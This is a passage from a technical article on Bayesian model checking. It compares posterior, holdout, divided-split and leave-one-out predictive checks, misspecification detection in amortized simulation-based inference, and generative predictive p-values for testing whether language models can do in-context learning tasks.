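where D is the discrepancy, y the real data and y_rep a replica. Rubin's version used quantities computed from the data alone. Gelman and his co-authors let D depend on θ as well, so that the analyst can measure the distance between the data and each plausible version of the model.

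Analysts applied a posterior predictive check to insurance records that gave the number of policyholders and deaths at each age from 35 to 64. Their model assumed that the death rate rises with age at an increasing pace. They measured discrepancy by adding up the squared gaps between actual and expected deaths, each divided by its variance. Data simulated from the model had a larger discrepancy than the real data in 6.3% of draws, giving a p-value of 6.3%. When they measured the gaps from the best-fitting curve instead, the p-value was 10%. They took this difference as a hint that the prior over curves was at fault, not the sampling model. A plot of the simulated data also showed that the misfit was worst at the older ages, which neither p-value could show.

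Gelman and colleagues advise choosing discrepancies that reflect the purpose of the analysis. In another of their examples, some models estimated a population's median very well but its total poorly, and a check on the sample total exposed the problem.

### Fifty readings that overwhelm the prior

In the earlier model, θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise variance is 1. If 50 readings average 10, that average lies 9.9 standard deviations from the centre of its prior predictive distribution, and the p-value is about 4 × 10⁻²³.

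The posterior has mean 500/51 = 9.80 and variance 1/51. The average of a 50-reading replica is also centred on 9.80, with variance 1/51 + 1/50 = 0.040 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The real average is now only 0.99 standard deviations from the centre. About 16% of replicas have a higher average, so the two-sided p-value is 0.32 and the model passes the check.

| Number of readings averaging 10 | Posterior mean | Prior predictive p-value | Posterior predictive p-value |
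|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 9.09 | 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.04 |
| 50 | 9.80 | 4.1 × 10⁻²³ | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 9.99 | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | 0.82 |

The two p-values move in opposite directions as readings accumulate, because the posterior check detects the conflict only while the prior distorts the fit. With a prior variance of 0.01 instead of 1, the posterior mean after 50 readings would be 3.3, and the real average would lie about 41 standard deviations from the replicas. Gelman and colleagues saw the same effect in a study of children's temperament, where a strong prior that described the wrong two classes of children gave a p-value of essentially zero.

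Whether 0.32 is the right verdict depends on how the analyst will use the model. An error of 0.2 hardly matters when predicting another reading of the same quantity, because the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Gelman, Meng and Stern write that posterior replication treats the prior as "an outmoded first guess", whereas prior replication treats it as a true description of a population. They also give an example in which the prior check is the misleading one. A hundred readings average 5.1, the largest is 8.1, and the prior for their mean is uniform between roughly −100,000 and 100,000. The posterior check on the largest reading gives an unremarkable 15%. The prior predictive distribution puts the largest reading in the tens of thousands, so 8.1 looks far too small, even though the prior doesn't harm the estimate.

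The epidemiologist Sander Greenland disagrees in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, an email exchange on Gelman's blog. In one of Gelman's examples, an observation of 500 conflicts badly with the prior but passes the posterior check. Greenland would suspect a recording error of orders of magnitude in the earlier or the current data, so he would report the inconsistency and refuse to combine the two. Gelman replies that the posterior is fine for future inferences, but adds that a model can predict well for groups already in the data and badly for new groups, because its predictions for new groups rely only on the prior.

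This qualification matters for any system that applies one fixed prior to a series of new cases. In the example above, the 50 readings correct the estimate of only one quantity. If the system estimates the next quantity from the same prior and a single reading of 10, its estimate is 5 again. The check's result was correct for the updated model, but it was not evidence that the prior was fit for reuse.

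### Why the p-values cluster near one half

Posterior predictive checks also pass too easily because the analyst judges the model by the same data used to fit it. *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2024) shows the effect when the average is used to check a normal model. Suppose the model is correct, but the readings happen to average more than the true mean θ. The posterior moves up with them, so the replicated data sets centre on the observed average wherever it falls. With many readings, the one-sided p-value is then always close to 0.5. A **calibrated** p-value would be uniform for a correct model, falling below 0.05 in 5% of data sets and below 0.5 in half of them.

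The same thing happens when the sampling model is badly wrong. Moran and her co-authors replace the normal data with draws from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that the sample average does not converge as the sample grows. The p-value for the average still converges to 0.5, because the posterior mean follows the observed average.

How well a posterior predictive p-value is calibrated depends on how closely the discrepancy is tied to the parameter estimates. The p-value converges to 0.5 when the two are perfectly correlated, and it is calibrated when they are independent. For example, the scatter of normal readings is independent of their average. If the 50 readings had a variance of 4 instead of the assumed 1, their variance would lie about 15 standard deviations above that of the replicas, and the check would catch the fault. Using such a discrepancy in effect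 tests the sampling model through p(y|t), the factor Evans and Moshonov reserve for that purpose. In a complicated model, however, it is often hard to tell how closely a discrepancy is tied to the estimates.

Some statisticians recalibrate the p-value by comparing it with p-values from simulated data sets. The recalibrated p-value is uniformly distributed when the model is right, but Moran and colleagues show that recalibration does not always help detect a wrong model. In their example, two published recalibration methods also give uniform p-values for the Cauchy data.

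In the exchange with Greenland, Gelman argues that a p-value can be useful without being uniform. He says a posterior predictive p-value is a probability conditional on the data, and in that sense uses the data only once. It is the probability that replicated data would be more extreme than the real data on some feature, so a value near 0.5 means that the model reproduces that feature. He assumes that nearly every model he works with is false, and has no interest in a test that rejects true models 5% of the time. He wants to find the features that a model fails to reproduce, preferably by looking at graphs. Greenland answers that the calculation uses the data twice, and compares the practice to testing a classifier on its training data.

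Gelman's position is reasonable for an analyst who looks at several plots and knows what each discrepancy can reveal. It is less helpful for a system that has to raise an alarm at a fixed threshold, because the false-alarm rate of an uncalibrated p-value is unknown, and the p-value might never fall below 0.05. Greenland suggests always reporting a prior or recalibrated check next to the posterior one. This would take little extra work, and in the 50-reading example the prior check would have exposed the conflict.

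### Holding back part of the data

In a **holdout predictive check**, the analyst fits the model to part of the data, simulates new data from the fitted model, and compares the simulated data with the held-out part. Moran and colleagues prove that the p-values are calibrated in large samples if the discrepancy is approximately normal, and their simulations suggest that the p-values are also calibrated for some other discrepancies.

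The holdout check can have much more power than the posterior check. In one experiment, which fitted a linear model to data from a nonlinear process, the posterior check rejected the model in 12.6% of trials and the holdout check in 63.2%. Another experiment estimated 100 regression coefficients from 50 observations, using priors of different widths. With a very wide prior, the model fitted the noise and the holdout check rejected it, but the posterior check's p-value stayed near 0.5 for every prior. When topic models were fitted to *New York Times* articles, the holdout check rejected those with more than 200 topics, while the posterior check accepted even 1,000.

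None of this helps much with the conflict in the 50-reading example. Suppose the analyst fits the model to 25 readings and holds back the other 25, and both halves average 10. The posterior mean is 9.62, the average of 25 replicated readings has a standard deviation of 0.28, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.17. The model passes again because the first 25 readings have already outweighed the prior. Holding back data avoids using the same readings to both fit and check the model, but it doesn't stop the fitted readings from hiding a misplaced prior.

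The method also has drawbacks. It leaves less data for fitting the model and less for checking it, which can reduce power. The p-value depends on how the analyst happens to split the data, and she can't use a discrepancy that must be computed from all the observations together.

Li and Huggins independently developed the same check, which they call the single split check, and found a further limit. If the model can match the average value of the discrepancy, the probability of detecting a fault may stay below one no matter how much data the analyst collects. They therefore propose a **divided split check**, in which the analyst divides the data into groups, runs a separate holdout check in each, and tests whether the resulting p-values look uniform. This takes roughly as much computation in total as fitting the model once more.

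In one simulation, Li and Huggins fitted a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of counts equals their mean, to data with the right mean but about 200 times the variance. With the average as the discrepancy, the posterior check almost never detected the fault. The single split check detected it about 90% of the time and did not improve with more data, while the divided check's detection rate approached 100%. On records of delayed flights from New York, with a model that understated long delays, the detection rates were zero for the posterior check, about 50% for the single split check and nearly 100% for the divided check.

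The divided check needs plenty of data, though. It detected no misfit in a normal model of Simon Newcomb's 66 speed-of-light measurements from 1882, although two of the measurements are extremely low. The posterior and single split checks both detected the misfit, partly through different discrepancies. The posterior check had the most power of the three in a simulation with grouped data where the noise within groups had twice the assumed variance.

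Li and Huggins placed the true value at the 95th percentile of the prior and varied the prior's weight relative to the data. The single check rejected too often once the prior supplied about 10% of the information in the fit, and the divided check did so at about 1%. They treat these rejections as false alarms because the sampling model was correct, and they advise against using the checks in such cases, but the rejections are useful to someone looking for a misplaced prior. If the analyst divides the 50 readings into five groups of ten, each fit uses only half of its group, or five readings, so the prior still has influence. When every half-group averages 10, each group gives a one-sided p-value of 0.003, and five such values are clearly not uniform. The divided check would therefore detect the conflict that the posterior and holdout checks missed, but it would not show whether the prior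 or the sampling model caused the conflict.

An analyst can also choose how to split the data to target the fault they suspect. For a regression model of flight delays, a single check that held back observations from throughout the year gave a p-value of 0.63. When Li and Huggins fitted the model to the earlier part of the year and tested it on the later part, the p-value was below 0.001. Splitting by date can therefore reveal that a model fails on later data, which is how a change in the world would show up.

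### Leaving out one observation at a time

A leave-one-out check keeps almost all the data for fitting. For each observation, the analyst fits the model to all the others and calculates u, the probability the model gives to values below the observed one. If the model is good, the values of u should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Fitting the model once per observation would be slow, so analysts usually fit it once to all the data and reweight the posterior draws to approximate leaving out each observation.

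Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, address the dependence among this method's u values, which arises because each observation helps to fit the models that predict all the others. The dependence weakens as the data set grows, but it can be strong when a model is complex relative to the data. Standard tests of uniformity don't account for it, so they reject too rarely. In simulations with a correct model and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected in at most 0.2% of trials.

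Tesso and Vehtari propose three tests that allow for dependence. The best-calibrated test converts each u into a p-value, which is small when u is close to 0 or 1, and combines these p-values with a formula whose extreme values are not very sensitive to correlation. Its false-alarm rate stayed between 4.7% and 5.2% in all six settings. The new tests generally had more power than their competitors when the real data were skewed or had more extreme values than a normal model allows, but their power fell to zero when the data had fewer extreme values than the model predicted. This is expected for the best-calibrated test, because such data produce few values of u near 0 or 1.

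Leave-one-out checks are no better at detecting a prior that the data have outweighed. In the 50-reading example, the model predicts about 9.8 for each left-out reading from the other 49. The average u is then about 0.56 instead of 0.50, a shift too small to detect reliably with 50 readings.

### Generative models with the wrong prior

Developers of some generative models now deliberately ignore a bad prior when they generate new data. A variational autoencoder, for example, is a neural network that learns to turn a short list of numbers, called a hidden code, into an image or another data point. Its designer usually gives the codes a simple normal prior. After training, the codes that the network infers from real data often follow a different distribution, the **aggregated posterior**, and codes drawn from the prior produce unrealistic output. Many developers therefore keep the prior for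 training but draw new codes from an estimate of the aggregated posterior.

In *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, Dutta and Moran (2026) provide a check for this two-stage procedure. They train the model on one part of the data, infer codes from a second part, generate data from those codes, and compare the result with a third part. In a simulation, the true codes formed two clusters, but the model's prior assumed a single cluster centred on zero. Over 500 simulated data sets, the new check's p-values were approximately uniform, while data generated from the prior almost always failed.

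The check thus passed a procedure whose original prior was certainly wrong. Passing was correct for the output, since the generator no longer draws from that prior. This result holds only under certain conditions, chiefly that the signal is strong enough for the model to recover the codes and that the first two parts of the data are large relative to the third. A developer who wants to assess the prior itself can compare it directly with the aggregated posterior, an approach Dutta and Moran credit to Seth and colleagues.

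### Which check detects which fault

| Check | Misplaced prior that the data have outweighed | Wrong sampling model | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior predictive | Detects it | Detects some faults, but can confuse them with a bad prior | Also flags priors that do no harm |
| Posterior predictive | Misses it | Detects faults in features that the fit does not automatically match | P-values cluster near one half |
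| Holdout or single split | Usually misses it | Detects many faults, including overfitting | Less data for fitting and testing |
| Divided split | Can detect it when the groups are small | Detects subtle faults in large data sets | Weak in small data sets |
| Leave-one-out | Usually misses it | Detects skew and unexpected extremes, but not a lack of extremes | Needs reweighting and special tests |
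| Aggregated posterior | Ignores it by design | Detects generated data that differ from real data in the chosen feature | Needs three separate sets of data |

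## Can a network trained on simulations notice that reality differs from them?

All the checks so far require the analyst to compute a posterior or a prior predictive distribution. Many scientific models are computer programs that simulate data, and nobody can write down their likelihoods, so she cannot compute the posterior in the usual way. **Simulation-based inference** instead trains a neural network on the program's output.

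Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, explain the idea with a program that computes how far a ball flies, given the angle of the throw and a random tailwind:

1. Draw an angle from the prior, which covers 0 to 90 degrees.
2. Run the program to get a distance.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Train a network that takes a distance x and returns a distribution q(θ|x) over angles θ. Training minimises the average of −log q(θ|x), so it rewards the network for giving high probability to the angle that really produced each distance.

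For a distance of 13 metres, the trained network returns a distribution with two peaks, since a low throw and a high throw can both land there. It can process any new distance in a single pass, often within milliseconds. This is called **amortized inference** because the computation spent on training is spread over many later inferences, each of which needs little more. The usual alternative, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), draws samples from the posterior by evaluating the likelihood repeatedly, and must start again for every data set. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) mentions a project that applied amortized inference to more than a million data sets, which would have taken years with MCMC.

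### Why the network is more fragile than ordinary computation

If MCMC converges, it returns the posterior that follows from the model's assumptions, however bad those are. For the reading of 10 in the earlier example, it would return a mean of 5 and a variance of 0.5, which is odd but correct given the model. Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) point out in *BayesFlow 2*, which describes a widely used software library, that an amortized network can drift away from this answer when real data differ from the simulations. Its output may then not be the posterior of any model. This can happen because the training objective averages over simulated data and so doesn't constrain the network's behaviour on other data.

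In *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) report a network failing on data that are only mildly surprising under its model. They used the one-observation model in ten dimensions, with ten unknown quantities and one reading of each. When all ten readings were about 2, the correct posterior had a mean of about 1 and a variance of 0.5 for each quantity, but the network's variance collapsed to zero. The combined prior predictive p-value of those readings is about 0.03, so an ordinary check would barely have flagged them.

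Deistler and colleagues warn that a network given data outside the range of its training simulations cannot be relied on to return the answer for the nearest simulated data, or even a very wide posterior.

Rosso and Mayo (2025), in *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference*, illustrate the danger with a hypothetical example from coastal flooding. Modellers calibrate a storm-surge simulator on historical storms, which include few extreme winds and few cases where several causes of flooding coincide. When a rare Category 5 hurricane arrives, the network may confidently infer parameters that reproduce the observed water levels badly, for instance by underestimating the peak. Rosso and Mayo call this a "silent failure", and it matches the collapse that Mishra and colleagues measured.

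The difference between simulated and real data is called the **simulation gap**, and a bad prior can cause it as easily as a bad simulator. A ball thrown backwards lands outside the simulated range if the prior excluded negative angles, and so does a ball caught by a strong gust if the simulator allowed only weak winds. Schmitt and colleagues therefore define misspecification more broadly than most statisticians do, as a large distance between the true distribution of the data and the whole prior predictive distribution. This definition covers both prior-data conflict and misspecification in the narrower sense used elsewhere. It makes sense for a network because the prior also determines which training examples the network gets. More readings per data set may not correct for a misplaced prior, because the network may never have learned to handle readings unlike those it was trained on.

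### Checking the data before trusting the network

The standard calibration tests check whether the network's posteriors contain the true parameters as often as they should. Analysts run these tests on simulated data sets, where they know the true parameters, so a network can pass them all and still fail on real data that differ from the simulations.

Deistler and colleagues recommend starting with a prior predictive check, which means plotting histograms of the simulated data, or of summaries of them, and seeing whether the real values fall inside. This is quick, but it can miss unusual combinations of values. If two summaries always rise together in the simulations, a real data set with one high and one low can still fall inside both histograms.

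A more thorough method is to train a separate network to estimate the density p(x) of the simulated data, then compare the density at the real data with the densities at simulated datasets. This is essentially Box's check with a learned density, and it can catch unusual combinations of values. Both methods can be used before training the inference network. For images or long time series, Deistler and colleagues point to methods that check a compressed version of the data instead.

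Chakraborty, Nott and Evans (2022), in *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference*, adapt the divergence check of Nott and colleagues so that it needs only simulations. They draw many pairs of parameters and data summaries and fit a mixture of normal distributions to the pairs. For any value of the summaries, the mixture gives an approximate posterior by a simple formula, so the divergence takes little computation, both for the real data and for many simulated data sets. The check targets the prior but, like its predecessor, assumes that the sampling model is sound, so neither method can tell a bad prior from a bad simulator. The mixture may also be inaccurate far from most of the simulations, where a severe conflict would put the data.

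### Measuring the gap in learned summaries

Most neural systems for inference on complex data have two parts. A summary network compresses each data set into a short list of numbers, and an inference network turns these numbers into a posterior. Schmitt and colleagues check the summary numbers for the simulation gap, the difference between simulated and real data.

One method adds a penalty during training that pushes the network's summaries of simulated data towards a standard normal distribution. After training, it measures how far the summaries of the real data sets are from the simulated ones, using the **maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD). The MMD uses a similarity score that is high for nearby points and close to zero for distant ones. The squared MMD is the average similarity among simulated points, plus the average among real points, minus twice the average between the two groups. To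 set a threshold, the method repeatedly draws as many simulated data sets as there are real ones and records how large the MMD becomes by chance.

The test did well in several applications. In a model of tumour growth, the researchers imitated tissue death at a rate of 75%, which the simulator did not include, and the MMD values with and without the fault did not overlap. In a model of human reaction times, the MMD rose with the share of fast guesses and of slow, distracted responses. The fault also damaged the inference in this model. With 10% of the data contaminated by slow responses, the network's posterior differed considerably from the one MCMC gave for the same wrong model. In a model of COVID-19 outbreaks, five data sets were enough to bring the rate of missed detections close to zero. The test generally has little power with very few data sets, which is a problem when the only data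 come from one unusual hurricane.

The test's main weakness appeared in the simplest experiment. The task was to estimate the two means of a two-dimensional normal distribution from 100 observations. Two summaries, the sample averages, are sufficient for this. With two summaries, the test detected every misplaced prior but missed wrong noise levels and contaminated observations. It detected all of these faults when given four summaries.

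Evans and Moshonov's factorisation explains this result, since two sufficient summaries discard the part of the data that tests the sampling model. Suppose the noise variance is 4 instead of 1. Across data sets, the variance of each sample average rises only from 1.01 to 1.04, and noticing that difference would take thousands of data sets. The scatter within a single data set would reveal the error immediately, but the summaries do not include it.

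This limit applies to any alarm based on summaries. Two data sets with the same summaries get the same alarm score and the same posterior, so a feature that the summaries discard cannot change the network's posterior. Schmitt and colleagues found that the two-summary network stayed close to the assumed model's posterior under these faults, while the four-summary network, which detected them, made larger errors. But the assumed model's posterior can itself be wrong. With a noise variance of 4, the correct standard deviation for each mean is 0.20, and the assumed model gives 0.10. The two-summary network would therefore report error bars half as wide as they should be, with no alarm.

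A developer who wants to detect faults should therefore keep more summaries than the estimate requires. *BayesFlow 2* recommends at least two to four times as many summaries as parameters. Extra summaries make detection more likely, but training rewards the network only for keeping information that helps estimate the parameters, so the summaries may still omit the feature that differs between reality and the simulator.

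### Comparing two kinds of posterior

Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, avoid summaries altogether. They fit the same model in two ways and check whether the predictions agree. The ordinary posterior is the distribution Q over parameters that minimises

−Σ ∫ log p(yᵢ|θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q‖prior),

where the sum runs over the observations and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The **predictively oriented posterior** minimises

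−Σ log ∫ p(yᵢ|θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q‖prior).

The two versions differ only in the order of the logarithm and the average. The ordinary version scores each value of θ separately, so with enough data it settles on the least bad one. The predictively oriented version scores the blend of their predictions, so it can keep several values if they predict better together than any one does alone. When the model is right, both versions should settle on the true value.

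The fair coin from earlier, with only 25% and 75% heads as hypotheses, shows the difference. After 53 heads in 100 tosses, the ordinary posterior favours 75% by 729 to 1 and predicts heads about 75% of the time. The predictively oriented posterior splits its weight almost evenly and predicts about 53%, and the gap between the two predictions reveals that neither hypothesis is right.

The test works only when such a blend exists. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time and the hypotheses are 50% and 60%, no blend predicts more than 60% heads. Both posteriors put nearly all their weight on 60%, so their predictions agree and the test finds no problem, although the model is badly wrong. The test also doesn't check the prior, because if the sampling model is right, the two sets of predictions should converge as data accumulate even if the prior was misplaced.

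Liu and colleagues measure the disagreement as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two predictive distributions. To find out how much disagreement is normal, they simulate new data sets from the fitted model and compute both posteriors for each. In small regression problems, the observed disagreement was far outside the normal range when the model was wrong. Larger samples made the test more powerful, and more parameters made detection harder.

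Another experiment compared the two posteriors on a simulated seismic survey, which used 256 wave travel times between 16 sensors to estimate the wave speed in 441 cells of ground. With the correct sensor positions, they looked almost identical. When the model assumed wrong positions, they differed clearly, and the ordinary posterior was overconfident near the sensors. Computing both took only twice as long as computing one. But the formal test would have required solving the wave equations many more times, so the evidence is a visual comparison with no known false-alarm rate. Even for the formal test, the theory covers only regression models linear in their parameters, and it excludes normal priors. The method also needs the likelihood and its gradient, which many simulators cannot provide.

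### Retraining on real data: resolving the conflict or hiding it?

Once a developer knows about a simulation gap, she can improve the simulator, which is often slow and expensive, or try to make the network robust. Mishra and colleagues do the latter with **self-consistency training**. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood times the prior, divided by the posterior, equals p(x) for every value of θ. If the ratio varies with θ, the network's posterior must be wrong. Training can therefore penalise the variance of

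log p(x|θ) + log p(θ) − log q(θ|x)

over different values of θ. This requires real data but not the true parameters behind them.

For the earlier reading of 10, the first two terms add up to −26, −25 and −26 at θ = 4, 5 and 6, leaving out constants. The correct posterior has log densities of −1, 0 and −1 at these values, so the difference is −25 each time. An overconfident network with the right mean but a tenth of the correct variance has log densities of −10, 0 and −10. Its differences are −16, −25 and −16, and because they are unequal, the penalty pushes the network to widen its posterior.

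In the ten-dimensional example, this almost completely fixed the collapse, even for readings well beyond both the simulated data and the real data used in training. Mishra and colleagues report strong gains in robustness with as few as four real observations. They also prove that the method's target is the exact posterior of the specified model when the likelihood is known.

Self-consistency training corrects the network's computation but does not resolve the conflict between the model's assumptions and the evidence. For the reading of 10, even a perfectly repaired network returns the same posterior that did not reveal the conflict before.

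Training on real data with a self-consistency penalty can even make a conflict between the model and the data harder to find. Kucharský, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, note that after such training, data can count as familiar to the network even when the model is severely misspecified. A check that compares new data with everything the network has trained on may then miss the problem. A developer can prevent this by always comparing real data with simulated data only. The penalty also makes the conflict easy to measure, because its constant is the logarithm of p(x), the quantity Box's check requires. This value is 25 units lower for a reading of 10 than for a reading of 0. The developer still has to compute it and compare it with the values for simulated data.

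The guarantee no longer holds when the likelihood is unknown and a second network has to estimate it, because the two networks can be consistent with each other and both be wrong. Mishra and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the posterior network always returns the prior and the likelihood network's output does not depend on θ. These networks satisfy the condition perfectly. Kucharský and colleagues reduce the risk by applying the penalty to only one of the networks.

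A **learned error model** changes the assumptions. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) models real data as the simulator's output plus normally distributed error, and learns the error's size and shape from real observations. The paper compares methods on four tasks, using 100,000 simulations and 10,000 real observations. The scores below measure how often the posteriors contained the true parameters. Zero is ideal, positive scores mean underconfidence, and a score near −0.5 means the posteriors almost never contained the true parameters.

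| Task | What the simulations got wrong | Standard network | Self-consistency | Learned error model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells | No tissue death | −0.44 | −0.45 | 0.00 |
| Epidemic | No weekend reporting delays | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.05 |
| Pendulum | 5% noise instead of 20% | −0.45 | −0.41 | 0.19 |
| Starlight | Prior for the wrong population of stars | −0.29 | −0.49 | 0.01 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to self-consistency training because the method had to use a learned likelihood here. But even a perfect version would have targeted the posterior of the wrong model, so good coverage of the true values was not guaranteed.

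The learned error model comes closer to resolving the conflict, since it widens the posterior in response to the evidence and lets a developer see which features of the data the simulator fails to reproduce. But the method can express a correction only as error in the simulator's output. In the starlight task, the simulator was correct and only the prior was wrong, so someone who took the learned error literally would blame the wrong part of the model, as with the inflated noise estimate in Evans and Moshonov's example. O'Callaghan and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the chosen family of errors, and that bias may remain if the family cannot describe the real discrepancy.

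The method also needs many real observations. Its results were stable with more than 100, but coverage was poor with very few, and modellers facing their first Category 5 hurricane have only one. Self-consistency training might work with one observation if they could evaluate the likelihood, but it would return the exact posterior of a simulator that lacks the relevant physics.

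## Can a predictive check be run on a language model?

Suppose a user gives a language model a dozen film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review, which the model then labels. On the Bayesian reading of in-context learning, the model starts with a prior over the tasks the list could represent, such as judging sentiment or sorting by topic. The examples update this prior to a posterior over tasks, and the next label comes from the posterior predictive distribution.

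The theory behind this popular reading is narrow. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that Xie and colleagues proved their result for an ideal predictor trained on artificial text from a mixture of simple random processes, not for arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. However, small networks of the kind used in language models have come close to exact Bayesian predictions in controlled tests.

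Even if the reading is right, an analyst cannot apply a posterior predictive check directly. The check needs draws of θ from the posterior, and a language model contains no list of tasks and their probabilities to draw from. It only gives probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei, 2024) shows how to build a check from these probabilities alone.

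### Letting the model continue the data

The method works because a very long data set contains almost the same information as the hypothesis that produced it. Suppose a Bayesian with a uniform prior on a coin's probability of heads has seen three heads in four tosses, so she predicts heads with probability 2/3. She simulates a fifth toss from this prediction, updates as if it were real, simulates a sixth, and so on. The share of heads eventually settles. If she repeats the simulation many times from the same four tosses, the share settles at different values, which follow a Beta(4, 2) distribution, her posterior. She has sampled from her posterior using only one-step predictions, which a language model can also make.

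The **generative predictive p-value** applies this idea to a prompt. The analyst needs n real examples for the prompt and some held-out real examples, and she chooses a prompt length N and a number of rounds M:

1. Begin a round with the n real examples in the prompt.
2. Sample a new example from the model, including both the query and the response, and add it to the prompt. Continue until the prompt contains N examples.
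3. Treat this extended prompt as one hypothesis about the task. Keep it fixed and sample n further examples from the model, independently of each other. These form the replica.
4. Calculate the discrepancy of the replica and of the held-out data, given the extended prompt. The discrepancy is the average of −log probability per token, so it is high for text that the model considers improbable.
5. After M rounds, report the share of rounds in which the replica's discrepancy was at least as high as that of the held-out data.

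A small p-value means the real examples are less probable under the model than the examples it generates. The analyst then predicts that the model cannot do the task.

Jesson and colleagues call this discrepancy the negative log-likelihood (NLL). They also test a second discrepancy, the negative log marginal likelihood (NLML), which takes less compute because it skips step 2 and conditions only on the n real examples.

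The NLML and NLL p-values can disagree when there is uncertainty about which task the model faces. In an example from the paper, two models both predict a value with mean 0 and variance of almost exactly 1, and the real value is 0.5. Almost all of the variance comes from uncertainty about θ in the first model and from noise in the second. Their predictions are the same, so the NLML gives both a p-value of about 0.62. With the NLL, the paper's formulas give about 0.006 for the first model and 0.62 for the second. A low NLL p-value can therefore mean that the prompt contains too few examples to identify the task.

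### When the shortcut is exact

Jesson and colleagues prove that their p-value equals the posterior predictive p-value for held-out data when the extensions are infinitely long. The theorem assumes that the language model's predictions come from some Bayesian model in which the examples are independent given the hypothesis. It also assumes that different hypotheses imply different distributions of examples, since otherwise even an infinite data set could not identify the right one. The remaining technical conditions require well-behaved spaces of data and hypotheses, probabilities that are measurable functions of the hypothesis, and log-likelihoods with a finite average size under the prior.

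The extension has to stop at some finite N, and the paper does not bound the error this introduces. In an experiment with a known Bayesian model, generating two examples gave p-values close to those from the NLML version, while generating 100 gave p-values closer to those from the exact NLL version.

The equality also means that, like other holdout checks, the method can miss a misplaced learned prior if the examples in the prompt have already outweighed it. To test the learned prior itself, an analyst could start with no examples, which would turn the method into a prior predictive check. But the model would then have to work out the task from the instructions alone, and the paper did not test this case, since the smallest prompts in its experiments had two examples.

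### The experiments of 2024

Jesson and colleagues tested whether the p-value could separate tasks a model can do from tasks it cannot. For curves and images, they trained networks with the Llama-2 architecture from scratch. For text, they used Llama-2 7B, a pretrained language model with 7 billion parameters.

| Data | Tasks the model should manage | Tasks it should not | M | Generated examples (N − n) | Real examples in prompt (n) |
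|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy curves | Curves from random neural networks | Curves from a Gaussian process, which wiggle more | 40 | 200 | 2–200 |
| Small images | House numbers | Handwritten digits, photographs of objects | 100 | 8 | 2–8 |
| Text | Sentiment of film reviews, news topics | Whether two medical questions match, whether one sentence implies another | 20 | 10 | 4–64 |

The curve model learned from 8,000 data sets of 2,000 points each, and the test used 200 familiar and 200 unfamiliar data sets. On the text tasks in the third column, Llama-2 7B did only slightly better than guessing.

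The NLL check beat the trivial accuracy level, which was one half for text and two thirds for images, at every threshold from 0.01 to 0.5. The NLML had better precision (the share of flagged tasks that the model could not do), while the NLL had better recall (the share of tasks the model could not do that the check flagged). The NLL with a threshold of 0.05 was generally the most accurate.

This ranking did not hold for Gemma-2 9B, a Google language model. With the NLL, the check wrongly flagged many tasks that Gemma could do, whatever the threshold. The NLML was much more effective. An operator therefore cannot assume that the discrepancy that worked best on one model will work on another. The text experiments also used only 20 rounds, so the p-value moved in steps of 0.05, and thresholds of 0.01 and 0.05 flagged the same tasks.

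It is also unclear how much the text results measure ability. The discrepancy averages over all the tokens in an example, including those in the query. If a model gives "similar" and "different" a probability of one half each, the real label is as probable as any label the model generates, so the labels alone cannot be used to detect that it is guessing. Some of the signal on the medical questions probably came from their wording.

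Llama-2 dates from 2023 and Gemma-2 from 2024, and no one seems to have tested this p-value on a current language model. More recent research has mostly examined the premise that in-context learning is Bayesian.

### Is in-context learning Bayesian enough?

Data are **exchangeable** if every ordering of them has the same probability. Patients in a randomised trial are an example. For exchangeable data, a learner's predictions must satisfy the martingale property introduced earlier. The Bayesian who has seen three heads in four tosses satisfies it. Her probability of heads is 2/3, and after one more toss it will be 5/7 with probability 2/3 or 4/7 with probability 1/3, so its expected value is still 2/3.

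The generative p-value depends on this property because step 2 feeds the model its own output. Generated examples contain no new information about the world, so they should not shift the model's predictions on average. Falck and colleagues call such a shift an "introspective hallucination". They imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a language model to fill in the rest. If the property fails, the forecast for a patient can depend on whether the model fills in that patient's result first or last.

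Falck and colleagues showed models 50 coin tosses and let them generate more. With 25 generated tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Violations were more frequent with 100. On normally distributed numbers, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property within 50 generated values. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also violated it on a synthetic diagnosis task written in words.

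These results make it hard to choose an extension length for the generative p-value, because short extensions may not identify the task and long ones may drift. Falck and colleagues note that even rare errors add up over a long sequence. If each generated example has a 1% chance of causing drift, about 10% of extensions drift within 10 examples and 87% within 200. The text experiments generate only ten examples, which limits the drift but is far from the infinite extension that the theorem requires.

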